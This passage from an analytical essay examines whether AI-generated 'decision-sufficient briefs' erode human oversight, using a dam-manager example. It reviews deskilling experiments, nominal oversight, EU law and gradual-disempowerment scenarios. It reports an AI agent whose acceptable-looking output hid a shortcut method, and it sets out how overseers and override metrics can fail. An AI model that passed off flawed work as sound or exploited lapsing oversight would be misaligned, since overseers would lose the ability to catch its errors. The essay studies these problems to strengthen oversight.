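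The auditor's knowledge also affects what a clean result means. If an auditor who recognises everything important checks 100 omitted items and finds nothing important, they can be fairly confident that no more than about 3% of all the omitted items matter. For an auditor who recognises only one in five important items, the same result gives a limit of about 15%. But auditors who don't know about a danger are unlikely to know how often they would miss it, so the second auditor may well report 3% too.

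A less knowledgeable auditor can make up for the difference by reading five times as much if every important item has the same one-in-five chance of being recognisable to that auditor. Extra reading doesn't make up for it if the auditor recognises every misplaced flood warning but no structural defects. If flood warnings make up a fifth of the important items, the figures in the table stay the same, but an auditor who reads 1,497 items will probably find a flood warning and will never recognise a crack. Finding the warning may also convince everyone that the audit works.

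Better tools are a more promising reply. If a tool ranks the omitted items so that 10% of those the auditor reads are important, instead of 1%, an auditor who recognises one in five important items has an 87% chance of finding at least one in 100 items. The expert's chance with a random sample was 63%. The test of AI summaries gives some reason for optimism, because the models recognised a fact as urgent when they saw it alone, even though they often left it out when summarising a whole report. An AI system that reads the omitted items one by one might catch much of what it missed the first time.

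But a ranking tool is another filter. If it also treats the wall as irrelevant, it will put the crack near the bottom of the list, where the auditor is even less likely to find it than in a random sample. Someone who knows dams could test the tool or the auditor by planting items known to matter and counting how many are found, but the test would cover only the kinds of danger that person had thought of.

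Random samples are also poor at finding a single important item. If the crack is the only thing that matters among 10,000 omitted items, a sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it, no matter who reads it. Some dangers appear only when a reader puts two items together, such as a note that the spillway runs beside the wall and a report of a damp patch in the same place. A sample of 100 has about a one in 10,000 chance of containing both.

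## Does relying on AI wear down the abilities that questioning needs?

To audit a filter, a person must be able to recognise what matters, and that ability may weaken once an AI system takes over the reading. Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument for this worry in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mostly about industrial plants that long predates AI assistants.

### The operator kept for emergencies

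Engineers who automate a plant usually keep a human operator to take over if the automatic system fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, pointed out that this operator no longer gets to practise. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only watched the controls for years may be a beginner again, and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. They also need more skill than on a normal day, because they take over only when something has already gone wrong.

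Bainbridge thought that knowledge fades too. People more easily recall what they use often, and operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. She doubted that lectures could replace this experience. Former manual operators were monitoring many of the automated plants of her day, and she reported a concern that later generations would not have their skills.

Bainbridge also cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, since they would get the least practice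 from real failures. Users of a very good relevance filter would also get little practice, because they would rarely see an omission that mattered.

Her paper is an argument supported by a few studies, and it doesn't measure how quickly anyone loses a skill. The experiment by Kessel and Wickens fits her view, since people who had first controlled a system by hand were better at noticing its failures. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend her view to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. They argue that prolonged use of AI damages the abilities people need to oversee it. Their position paper presents no new data, and the recent experiments support a more limited claim.

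### Experienced doctors

The clearest test of deskilling would follow people who already had a skill. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it. That study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

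In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the system in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the system arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

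The clinics were taking part in a randomised trial, in which the date determined whether the AI system was on or off. But the trial did not randomise patients to the periods before and after the system arrived, so the comparison of those periods is observational. Around the same time, in January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the period before the system arrived and 1,382 in the period after, including those with AI. The doctors may simply have been in more of a hurry. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference to the result, but the researchers couldn't adjust for haste because they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

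Even if the AI system caused the fall in detection rate, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues say that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this point to argue against other explanations that involve time, but it also makes a rapid loss of skill less plausible. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, a few weeks without the system might bring their detection rate back up. The study can't show this, because the doctors were still using AI on other days.

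In another small study, by contrast, endoscopists who had trained with AI detection did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*). But the study was retrospective and covered only six people, so it is weak evidence that AI helps trainees.

### Losing the AI assistant

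Experiments with people who are practising or learning something are easier to interpret, because researchers can decide at random who gets AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked through a series of problems, some with an AI assistant that would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

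| Task | People analysed | Final problems solved, AI group and control group | Difference in standard deviations | Final problems skipped, AI group and control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% and 74% | 0.45 | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% and 77% | 0.20 | 10% and 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% and 89% | 0.42 | 8% and 1% |

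The first experiment probably overestimates the effect. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could reach three by copying the AI's answers, so that group probably kept more weak solvers. In the second experiment, the researchers used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the difference in problems solved fell by more than half. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

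Missed practice probably explains part of what remains. In the second experiment, the control group had just worked through 11 fraction problems alone, while 61% of the AI group said they had mostly asked for answers. Those people solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had mostly asked for hints or clarification, which was about the same as the control group. The participants chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison doesn't prove that hints are harmless, but the groups had done about equally well on the first test.

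Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels like more effort. If this also happens outside the laboratory, it could affect anyone who checks a filter. An auditor may need to read hundreds of items the filter omitted, and one who gives up early could easily miss the ones that matter.

### Who does the thinking

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers, most of them professional or freelance developers, learning an unfamiliar code library. They had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. All the participants then took a quiz without AI.

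The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. (The reported figure is 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%.) They did not finish significantly faster on average. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin also sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

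| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
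| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and more curious or able programmers may have chosen the better methods. Still, the bottom row shows why counting questions can mislead. Those four people each sent the assistant between 5 and 15 queries but learned the least, because they were asking it to solve the problem for them.

The assistant ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss of knowledge with tools that need less input, because some participants seemed to learn from working out what to ask.

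Other studies also suggest that the effect of using AI depends on who does the reasoning. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and others, in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse on their own. A version that acted more like a tutor reduced the harm but did not remove it. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students with an AI tutor learned more in less time than students in an active-learning class. The designers had made sure that the students did the reasoning steps themselves.

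Making help slightly harder to get may also matter. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

So people seem to keep or gain the skills that they still have to practise while using AI. For the dam manager, the important skill is judging whether a finding about the wall matters. A decision-sufficient brief removes that step, because the findings have already been filtered. An AI tutor that made the manager work out the spillway setting would give good practice in that task, but the manager would still never have to read an inspection report and judge whether its findings matter. This is an inference from what people practised in these experiments, none of which tested such a brief.

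The same reasoning suggests that some losses don't matter much. A manager who forgets how to calculate the flow through the spillway but still walks along the wall every week may be as likely as before to ask about a crack.

### Saying "I don't know"

People often ask a question because they have noticed that they don't know something. A manager who thinks "I don't know what state the wall is in" has a reason to send an engineer, while one who assumes the wall is sound does not. Many questions are never asked unless someone first admits ignorance, though admitting it doesn't guarantee a good question.

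*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this effect with 3,132 people. Participants were given six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from an AI model. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that the model almost always got wrong.

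In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. A replication found 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and every question included a reminder of this. Even then, those without AI declined 41% of the questions and those with it declined 8%. The last experiment used the same payments, but the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as a brief usually does. People without AI declined 39% of the questions, and people with it declined 7%.

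Across the experiments that scored correctness, unpaid participants with AI advice got about 9% of the questions right, and those without it got about 28%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants with AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for those without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants had no obvious way of knowing that, and it was reasonable to expect an AI model to know about films. The fall in correct answers is more worrying. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up correct answers they would have reached alone. The researchers have not tested whether "I don't know" answers would fall as much if the advice were usually right, as it would be in a good brief.

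In one of the experiments where advice was optional, unpaid participants asked for it on an average of 5.4 of the six questions. Many had presumably noticed that they didn't know the answer. They then treated the AI's reply as conclusive, although they could still have declined to answer. A reader of briefs may not even notice that they don't know something, because they read the answer before they have thought of the question.

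Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that searching the internet also leads people to overrate how well they can explain things. Marcoccia and colleagues, who cite this study, suspect that AI answers carry a greater risk, because a search may turn up sources that disagree, while an AI model gives a single answer. This is plausible, but their experiments compared AI advice with no advice, so the results don't show whether people learn less from an AI summary than from a web search.

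### How long the effects last

Marcoccia and colleagues measured people's answers only while the AI advice was available. They conclude that the advice changed people's willingness to admit ignorance rather than their capacity to do so. Money made people somewhat more willing, which supports this conclusion. A person who switches the AI off might say "I don't know" as readily as before.

Liu and colleagues, and Shen and Tamkin, tested people without the AI on the same day they had used it. Their results show that the effect can last a few minutes after people stop using the AI. A night's sleep or an hour of practice might remove it, and months of daily use might make it much worse.

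Some evidence covers longer periods. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Barcaui, in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI showed a lasting drop in performance. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records pointed more strongly to AI use generally improved more slowly, except for those linked to the teams for two elite programming competitions. The study is observational, so people who were already improving slowly may have turned to AI more. The elite programmers may have used AI in addition to practice rather than instead of it.

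*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in controlled experiments, AI often improves immediate performance but leaves later unaided ability unchanged or worse, depending on the design. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. Experiments can measure learning only in small numbers of people, and companies' records of AI use by millions don't show what those users have learned.

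The right remedy for the dam depends on whether the effect is temporary. If the manager is merely less alert while reading briefs, an occasional day without them might be enough. If ten years of briefs have worn away the manager's ability to read an inspection report, a day without briefs would only reveal the problem, and the dam would need someone who had kept practising. To tell a temporary effect from a lasting one, researchers would have to test people again after several weeks of working without AI.

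### New questions

None of these experiments measured whether people raised new questions. They counted correct answers, skipped problems, quiz points, patients with adenomas, and the times people declined to answer. Shen and Tamkin recorded what participants asked the assistant, but those questions were about tasks the researchers had set.

The results still give some reason for concern. Someone who is worse at finding errors, gives up sooner and rarely admits ignorance would probably have more trouble discovering a fault that nobody had mentioned. But a drop in test scores doesn't necessarily mean a drop in the quality of questions. In the psychology course that Raz and Kenett studied, students who asked better questions tended to do worse on the exam. A manager who saves two hours by reading a brief could also spend them wondering about the wall. The experiments had no equivalent of the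 wall, so they could not have detected this benefit.

The people who design AI systems don't seem to be studying deskilling much. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on the subject. But a keyword search can miss relevant work, and much of the research on deskilling appears in medicine, education and human-computer interaction.

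Some software developers have described effects more closely related to raising new questions. *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) reports a survey and interviews in which developers worried about gaps in their knowledge, partly because AI tools answered only the specific question and left out the wider context. A programmer who looks up one command in a manual may come across a warning about another, and a direct answer removes that chance even if the programmer's skills are intact. But some developers said that AI made them more creative by showing them approaches they hadn't considered. These are developers' impressions of older tools, and they don't show whether anyone asked a question they would otherwise have missed.

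## When does oversight become nominal while its formal powers stay intact?

People can lose control of an AI system without losing any skill. An *overseer* is a person or body with the authority to question, stop or reverse what the system does. Suppose the dam manager is an overseer who can legally overrule any recommendation or switch the AI system off, and the briefs are good. In the first year the manager follows most of the recommendations and overrules a few, and is right each time.

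Before there were briefs, the manager read inspection reports to decide about the spillway, and came across other things in them, such as a damp patch or a farmer's complaint about seepage. The manager no longer needs to read those reports. The manager still asks questions, but about what the briefs contain, such as how reliable the rain forecast is. After some years, nobody can remember the manager asking about the wall. The manager could still order an inspection tomorrow, but sees nothing in the incoming paperwork that would prompt one.

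By then the oversight is *nominal*. Its formal powers are intact, but the person who holds them can no longer use them to find or correct errors. Nobody has broken a rule or hidden anything, and the manager's record on the spillway is excellent. That record may even delay discovery of the problem, because a ministry checking whether the oversight works will probably look at past decisions, which are the ones the briefs were written for.

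No study has followed an overseer through all these steps. The evidence covers some of them, mostly over a few hours.

### Four things an overseer needs

Real oversight takes authority, information, ability and motive. A manager who lacks only one of them will still fail to deal with the crack.

| What the manager lacks | What happens |
|---|---|
| Authority | The manager sees that the crack is serious but cannot order a repair |
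| Information | The finding never reaches the manager |
| Ability | The manager reads the finding and takes it for ordinary wear |
| Motive | The manager suspects a problem but lets it pass, because raising it means a month of extra work |

Lawyers can check from the documents whether the manager has authority. The other three depend on how the manager spends the working day.

Strength in one condition can't make up for the absence of another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evidence of a serious fault reaches the manager 90% of the time, and that the manager then recognises the fault 80% of the time and acts on it 90% of the time. The manager deals with 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of serious faults. If briefs cut the share of faults whose evidence reaches the manager to 5%, the manager deals with under 4%. If the manager's ability to recognise faults has meanwhile fallen to 20%,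 restoring all the reports raises that only to about 16%.

An overseer's motive to check can weaken because the AI system is good. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a formal model to show that people have less reason to stay attentive as an AI system improves, so a better system can lead to worse results overall. This can happen if overseers bear only part of the loss from a mistake. Suppose that checking a brief costs the manager $1 and always catches an error, and that an uncaught error costs $100, of which the manager bears half. If 3% of briefs are wrong, the manager expects to lose $1.50 per brief by not checking, so she checks them all. If an improved system is wrong only 1.5% of the time, she expects to lose $0.75, so she stops checking. The total expected cost per brief then rises from $1 to $1.50.

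### Weber's minister

Long before AI, people worried about overseers who depend on better-informed subordinates. The German sociologist Max Weber described modern bureaucracy as a hierarchy of trained, specialised officials who follow rules. His account appeared in 1921 and 1922, after his death (Sager and Rosser, 2021, *Weberian Bureaucracy*).

In his essay on bureaucracy, included in Gerth and Mills's English selection of his work, Weber compared a political leader facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts. He thought this was true whether the leader was a king, an elected president or a parliament. One of his examples was Frederick the Great of Prussia, who had about as much formal authority as anyone can have. His decrees against serfdom still came to little because the officials treated them as an amateur's passing ideas.

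Weber thought that officials increase their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret, and that they prefer a badly informed parliament to a well-informed one. He made an exception for people in business, who often know more about their own field than officials do because they have their own source of information and their livelihood depends on using it.

Unlike the king's officials, a relevance filter can leave the dam manager uninformed without keeping secrets or having interests of its own. The manager may be free to open every file but have no reason to. The king was also better off in one way, because officials quarrel, gossip and resign, and a minister who distrusts one department can ask another. Asking another department would not help if they all used the same AI system. Weber's argument was a generalisation from history, and some ministers do get their way against their officials,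 so it doesn't show how often experts prevail over the people in charge.

### Policies that rely on a human check

Many governments try to make algorithms safe by requiring a person to review their output. US policymakers are quickly making this their default safeguard for AI in government, according to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026).

Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He found that they share an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The research he reviewed suggests that people mostly can't. He adds that the policies can do harm, because a promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and for the agency and its supplier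 to avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. According to the Ford School, he also cited time pressure in 2025, since overseers often have many cases to get through on a tight schedule.

In Green's cases, oversight can fail without the overseers losing any ability. If a caseworker could never tell a good risk score from a bad one, the oversight was nominal from the first day. The dam manager, by contrast, began as a capable overseer, so a test when the system was introduced would not have revealed a problem.

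Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an AI agent repeatedly asks for approval, its user approves with less and less attention, loses touch with the work, and becomes less able to judge the next request. They suggest that training could make this worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, and later users will find it even harder to notice a problem.

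Some evidence supports parts of this argument. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an AI agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed the tests. They also cite real but limited evidence of skill loss. They raise the training loop as a possibility, but no one has observed it. Most skill experiments compare people who use AI with people who don't, so they can't show that overseeing AI harms skill beyond the effect of doing less of the work oneself.

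Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The difference between search engines and agents is important, but the claim about speed is a prediction, and people may learn which agents to watch closely.

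### Right answers from the wrong method

Samir Passi, one of Mitchell's co-authors, also wrote *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) with Ranjit Singh for Data & Society, a research institute. Because the two works share an author, their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent groups. But the report draws on new fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks.

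In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The scientists expected it to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent's final numbers were within the accepted range, so they would have passed a check of the output. But when the scientists went through its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

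The numbers would have been enough for a reader who only wanted the average, but they didn't show how much the flies differed, or that the method would fail with a less typical fly. So an overseer who judges an agent by its results may keep approving a bad method until it produces a bad result.

Access to the full record may not help much either. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that was asked which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. Overseers with the log have the information, but few would read it to check two city names.

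The fieldwork is evidence that a correct answer can hide a faulty method, but it doesn't show how often overseers miss the fault. Here the scientists found it. They knew the subject, had time, and were there to test the agents, while an ordinary user may have none of these advantages. Beyond this evidence, Passi and Singh argue that overseers need to know the system, observe what it does, have control over it, and have the chance to intervene in time. They also argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. Without these conditions, they write, users become "moral crumple zones", researcher Madeleine Elish's term for people who take the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

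### 3,002 screening decisions

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested how seeing an AI recommendation affects people's judgements. At MIT Solve, a programme that funds social entrepreneurs, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether 48 global health proposals should go through to the next round. They judged some proposals alone, some with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject, and some with both the recommendation and its written reasons. They could always read the full application, with a timer set to two and a half minutes.

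An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, gives the detailed rates of agreement. The figures for people working alone show how often they happened to make the choice that GPT-4 recommended.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Agreement when working alone | With the recommendation | With the recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
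| Reject on factual grounds, such as having no prototype | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on grounds of judgement, such as low quality | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The written reasons made the most difference on questions of judgement, where evaluators had the least to check them against, and no reliable difference when the grounds were factual. Overall, experts and non-experts responded similarly.

Nobody withheld anything from these evaluators, so a lack of information can't explain why they agreed more. But they may have been right to agree. The published paper reports that both groups with AI did better than people working alone, and that adding reasons didn't improve results further. In the earlier version, only the group that saw recommendations without reasons did better. The published paper also reports signs that the reasons led people to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential.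 If so, the evaluators may have raised average quality while rejecting some of the best ideas.

The experiment shows that people's decisions move toward an AI system's recommendations almost at once, but its sessions lasted no more than 90 minutes, so it can't show whether oversight weakens over years. The evaluators could only pass or reject, with no opportunity to ask whether the programme was using the right criteria, so the experiment couldn't measure whether AI support made such questions rarer.

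### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

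These duties do not apply yet. An amending law known as the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

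Someone who received only decision-sufficient briefs could do some of what Article 14 describes, such as reversing a recommendation or stopping the system, and training could teach them the system's limits. But they would struggle to notice anomalies, which often have no bearing on the immediate decision, so briefs alone would probably not be enough. The article still gives providers considerable discretion, because it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate" and requires providers to enable oversight, not to show that overseers find errors. It also does little to motivate overseers beyond the point about over-reliance.

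Article 6 exempts some systems from these duties if they only do preparatory work for a human assessment, pose no significant risk and don't materially influence the decision. A supplier could claim this exemption for a relevance filter by arguing that selecting material for a brief is preparatory work. The argument seems weak, because a filter that leaves out the crack influences the decision about the wall.

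Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article doesn't define how much a human has to do. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the oversight must be meaningful and more than a "token gesture". The person who carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

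Suppose a loan officer receives a brief that recommends refusing an application. If the brief contained only an instruction to refuse, it could still be decision-sufficient in the formal sense, but an officer who simply followed it would not meet these guidelines. If the brief set out everything bearing on the application, an officer who really weighed it might meet them, but couldn't confirm from the brief that it included all the relevant data.

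In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender formally makes the decision. The same reasoning might apply to a brief that nearly always determines the final decision. But Article 22 of the GDPR protects individuals from particular decisions about them, so a bank could follow it in every case without anyone asking whether the bank should be using the model at all.

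### Telling real oversight from nominal oversight

Organisations that want to show their overseers are doing something often count overrides. The count is not proof on its own, as shown by a hypothetical example of three overseers who each review 1,000 recommendations.

| Overseer | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Override rate | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
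| Alert, with a good system | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Inattentive, with a poor system | 200 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 180 |
| Guessing, with a good system | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2% | 40 |

A low override rate may mean that the system is excellent or that the overseer has stopped checking its recommendations. A high rate isn't reassuring either, because in research that Green reviewed, some people overrode algorithms and made the result worse. To interpret the rate, somebody has to know independently which recommendations were wrong. The rate also leaves out decisions that nobody raised.

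A better sign is whether overseers ask about things outside the brief. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers request more information when the stakes rise, reasoning that someone who has stopped asking has probably stopped reviewing, but they report no test of this. Counting every question would mislead, as it would have for Shen and Tamkin's programmers who kept asking the AI to fix their code. Counting only questions about subjects the brief never mentioned would be more informative. That count would also stop working if managers had to meet a quota, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could turn such monitoring into surveillance of their staff.

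The ministry could also record who first raised each matter that came up for decision. Suppose six of the manager's 40 decisions a year used to begin with the manager's own suspicions, and three years after the briefs arrived, none do. This is a warning sign, but it could also mean the AI system now raises the same six matters sooner. The ministry would have to check whether anyone still raises matters of that kind.

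Planted errors can test an overseer directly, as they could a filter's auditor. In a similar test, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos gave education experts identical student work with a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient and was labelled as coming from a person or an AI system (*Why do experts miss AI's errors*, 2026). The experts were more likely to accept a wrongly harsh score if they believed it came from AI, according to Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026). As that title suggests, overseers who say they distrust an AI system may still not check it carefully.

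An error in a brief tests only whether the manager examines its contents. To learn whether the manager would notice something the brief leaves out, the ministry could have an inspector file a report of a fictitious defect in the wall and see whether the manager ever asks about it. A manager who fails this test may still be competent, and may have received nothing that would lead to the question.

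### Boards and parliaments

One might object that oversight has always looked like this. Company directors approve accounts they couldn't have prepared, and members of parliament vote on the budgets of nuclear programmes without knowing physics. If this kind of oversight works tolerably well, so should oversight by a dam manager with good briefs.

The objection is right that overseers need not understand everything themselves. But boards and parliaments don't rely only on briefs from the people they oversee. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways the US Congress can oversee government agencies. It can examine what agencies do, which they called a police patrol, or wait for citizens or interest groups to complain, which they called a fire alarm. They argued that Congress mostly prefers fire alarms, and that this can work well. People who complain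 can bring a legislator a question that no agency would have raised and that the legislator hadn't thought of.

Britain's Post Office scandal shows how much alarms matter and how slowly they can work. From 1999 the Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, which sometimes reported shortfalls that did not exist. Hundreds of people who ran local branches were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting. The company's directors, the government that owned it, and the courts all had the power to question the system, but for years the Post Office assured them that it was robust. The branch managers knew they had not taken the money that appeared to be missing. They, a few journalists and some members of parliament kept raising the matter, and in 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs capable of causing such shortfalls.

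Formal overseers can therefore fail for a long time even when people around them know that something is wrong. Without those people, the error might never have come out. The dam manager is in a similar position to a parliament only if the farmer downstream can still reach the manager. If the AI system also reads the farmer's letters and decides which ones matter, the same system filters both the farmer's warning and the inspection report.

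### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe what could happen if this spread through a whole society. They argue that states and economies serve people's interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because these institutions can't run without human work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and officials can refuse an order. If AI systems did that work, people would lose the leverage that came from being needed.

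Nominal oversight would weaken deliberate steering. In one of Kulveit and colleagues' scenarios, politicians still make the decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Elections continue and oversight boards keep their powers. The decisions become too complex for people to review unaided, so they rely on more AI for help. People remain sovereign in name but have less and less influence over what happens.

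Normally, other institutions can catch an overseer's failure. A newspaper might report it, or voters might remove the minister responsible. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these checks could weaken together, because the same incentives to use AI apply everywhere and because power gained in one area can bring influence in another. For example, a company that profits from AI can lobby against rules that would limit it.

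Their argument is conceptual and doesn't establish how likely this outcome is or how fast it would come. Their closest real comparison is with states that rely on oil revenue and depend less on taxpayers, which they describe as less responsive to citizens. But those states still need human soldiers and officials, and they differ from one another in many ways besides their income. The argument also doesn't show that briefs would cause the loss of influence. Even overseers who understood exactly what was happening could lack the means or the motive to stop it if every company and country feared falling behind by keeping humans in charge.

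Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the trend, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems, or how complex legislation has become. They leave open how to tell AI that strengthens people's influence from AI that displaces it. Measuring the share of decisions made by AI wouldn't distinguish the two at the dam, because the manager still makes every decision about the spillway.

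## Can specialists or AI systems raise the questions instead?

Somebody has to ask about the wall in time, but it doesn't have to be the dam manager. An engineer or the AI system may be better at it. People who think decision-sufficient understanding is enough can make four arguments, some much better than others: everyone already depends on experts, the manager can ask an AI system for more detail at any time, such a system can raise questions and report its own errors, and briefs free up time for wider study.

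### Depending on experts

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could gather the evidence for some of these beliefs, but not all. Almassi (2007) explains in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* that the world is too vast and one person's time and intellect are too limited. Experts also rely on others. Hardwig gives the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. He concludes that relying on someone else's judgement is sometimes more rational than thinking a matter through for oneself.

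This argument is strong in the case of the dam. A manager who spent a month studying structures would still be worse than an engineer at judging a crack, and would have neglected the spillway in the meantime. If some engineers have broad understanding and report what worries them, the manager can work from briefs.

But a layperson still has to decide which expert to listen to. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that can help when experts disagree: how well each one argues, how many other experts agree, what credentials they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right. He thinks track records may be the best of these. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether an eclipse happens when the astronomer predicted.

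An expert's track record of good answers is weak evidence of whether they raise new questions, because nobody keeps a list of the questions they failed to ask. Goldman's layperson also hears two experts disagree, whereas a manager who has read only "heavy rain, open" has no disagreement to judge and no reason to call a structural engineer.

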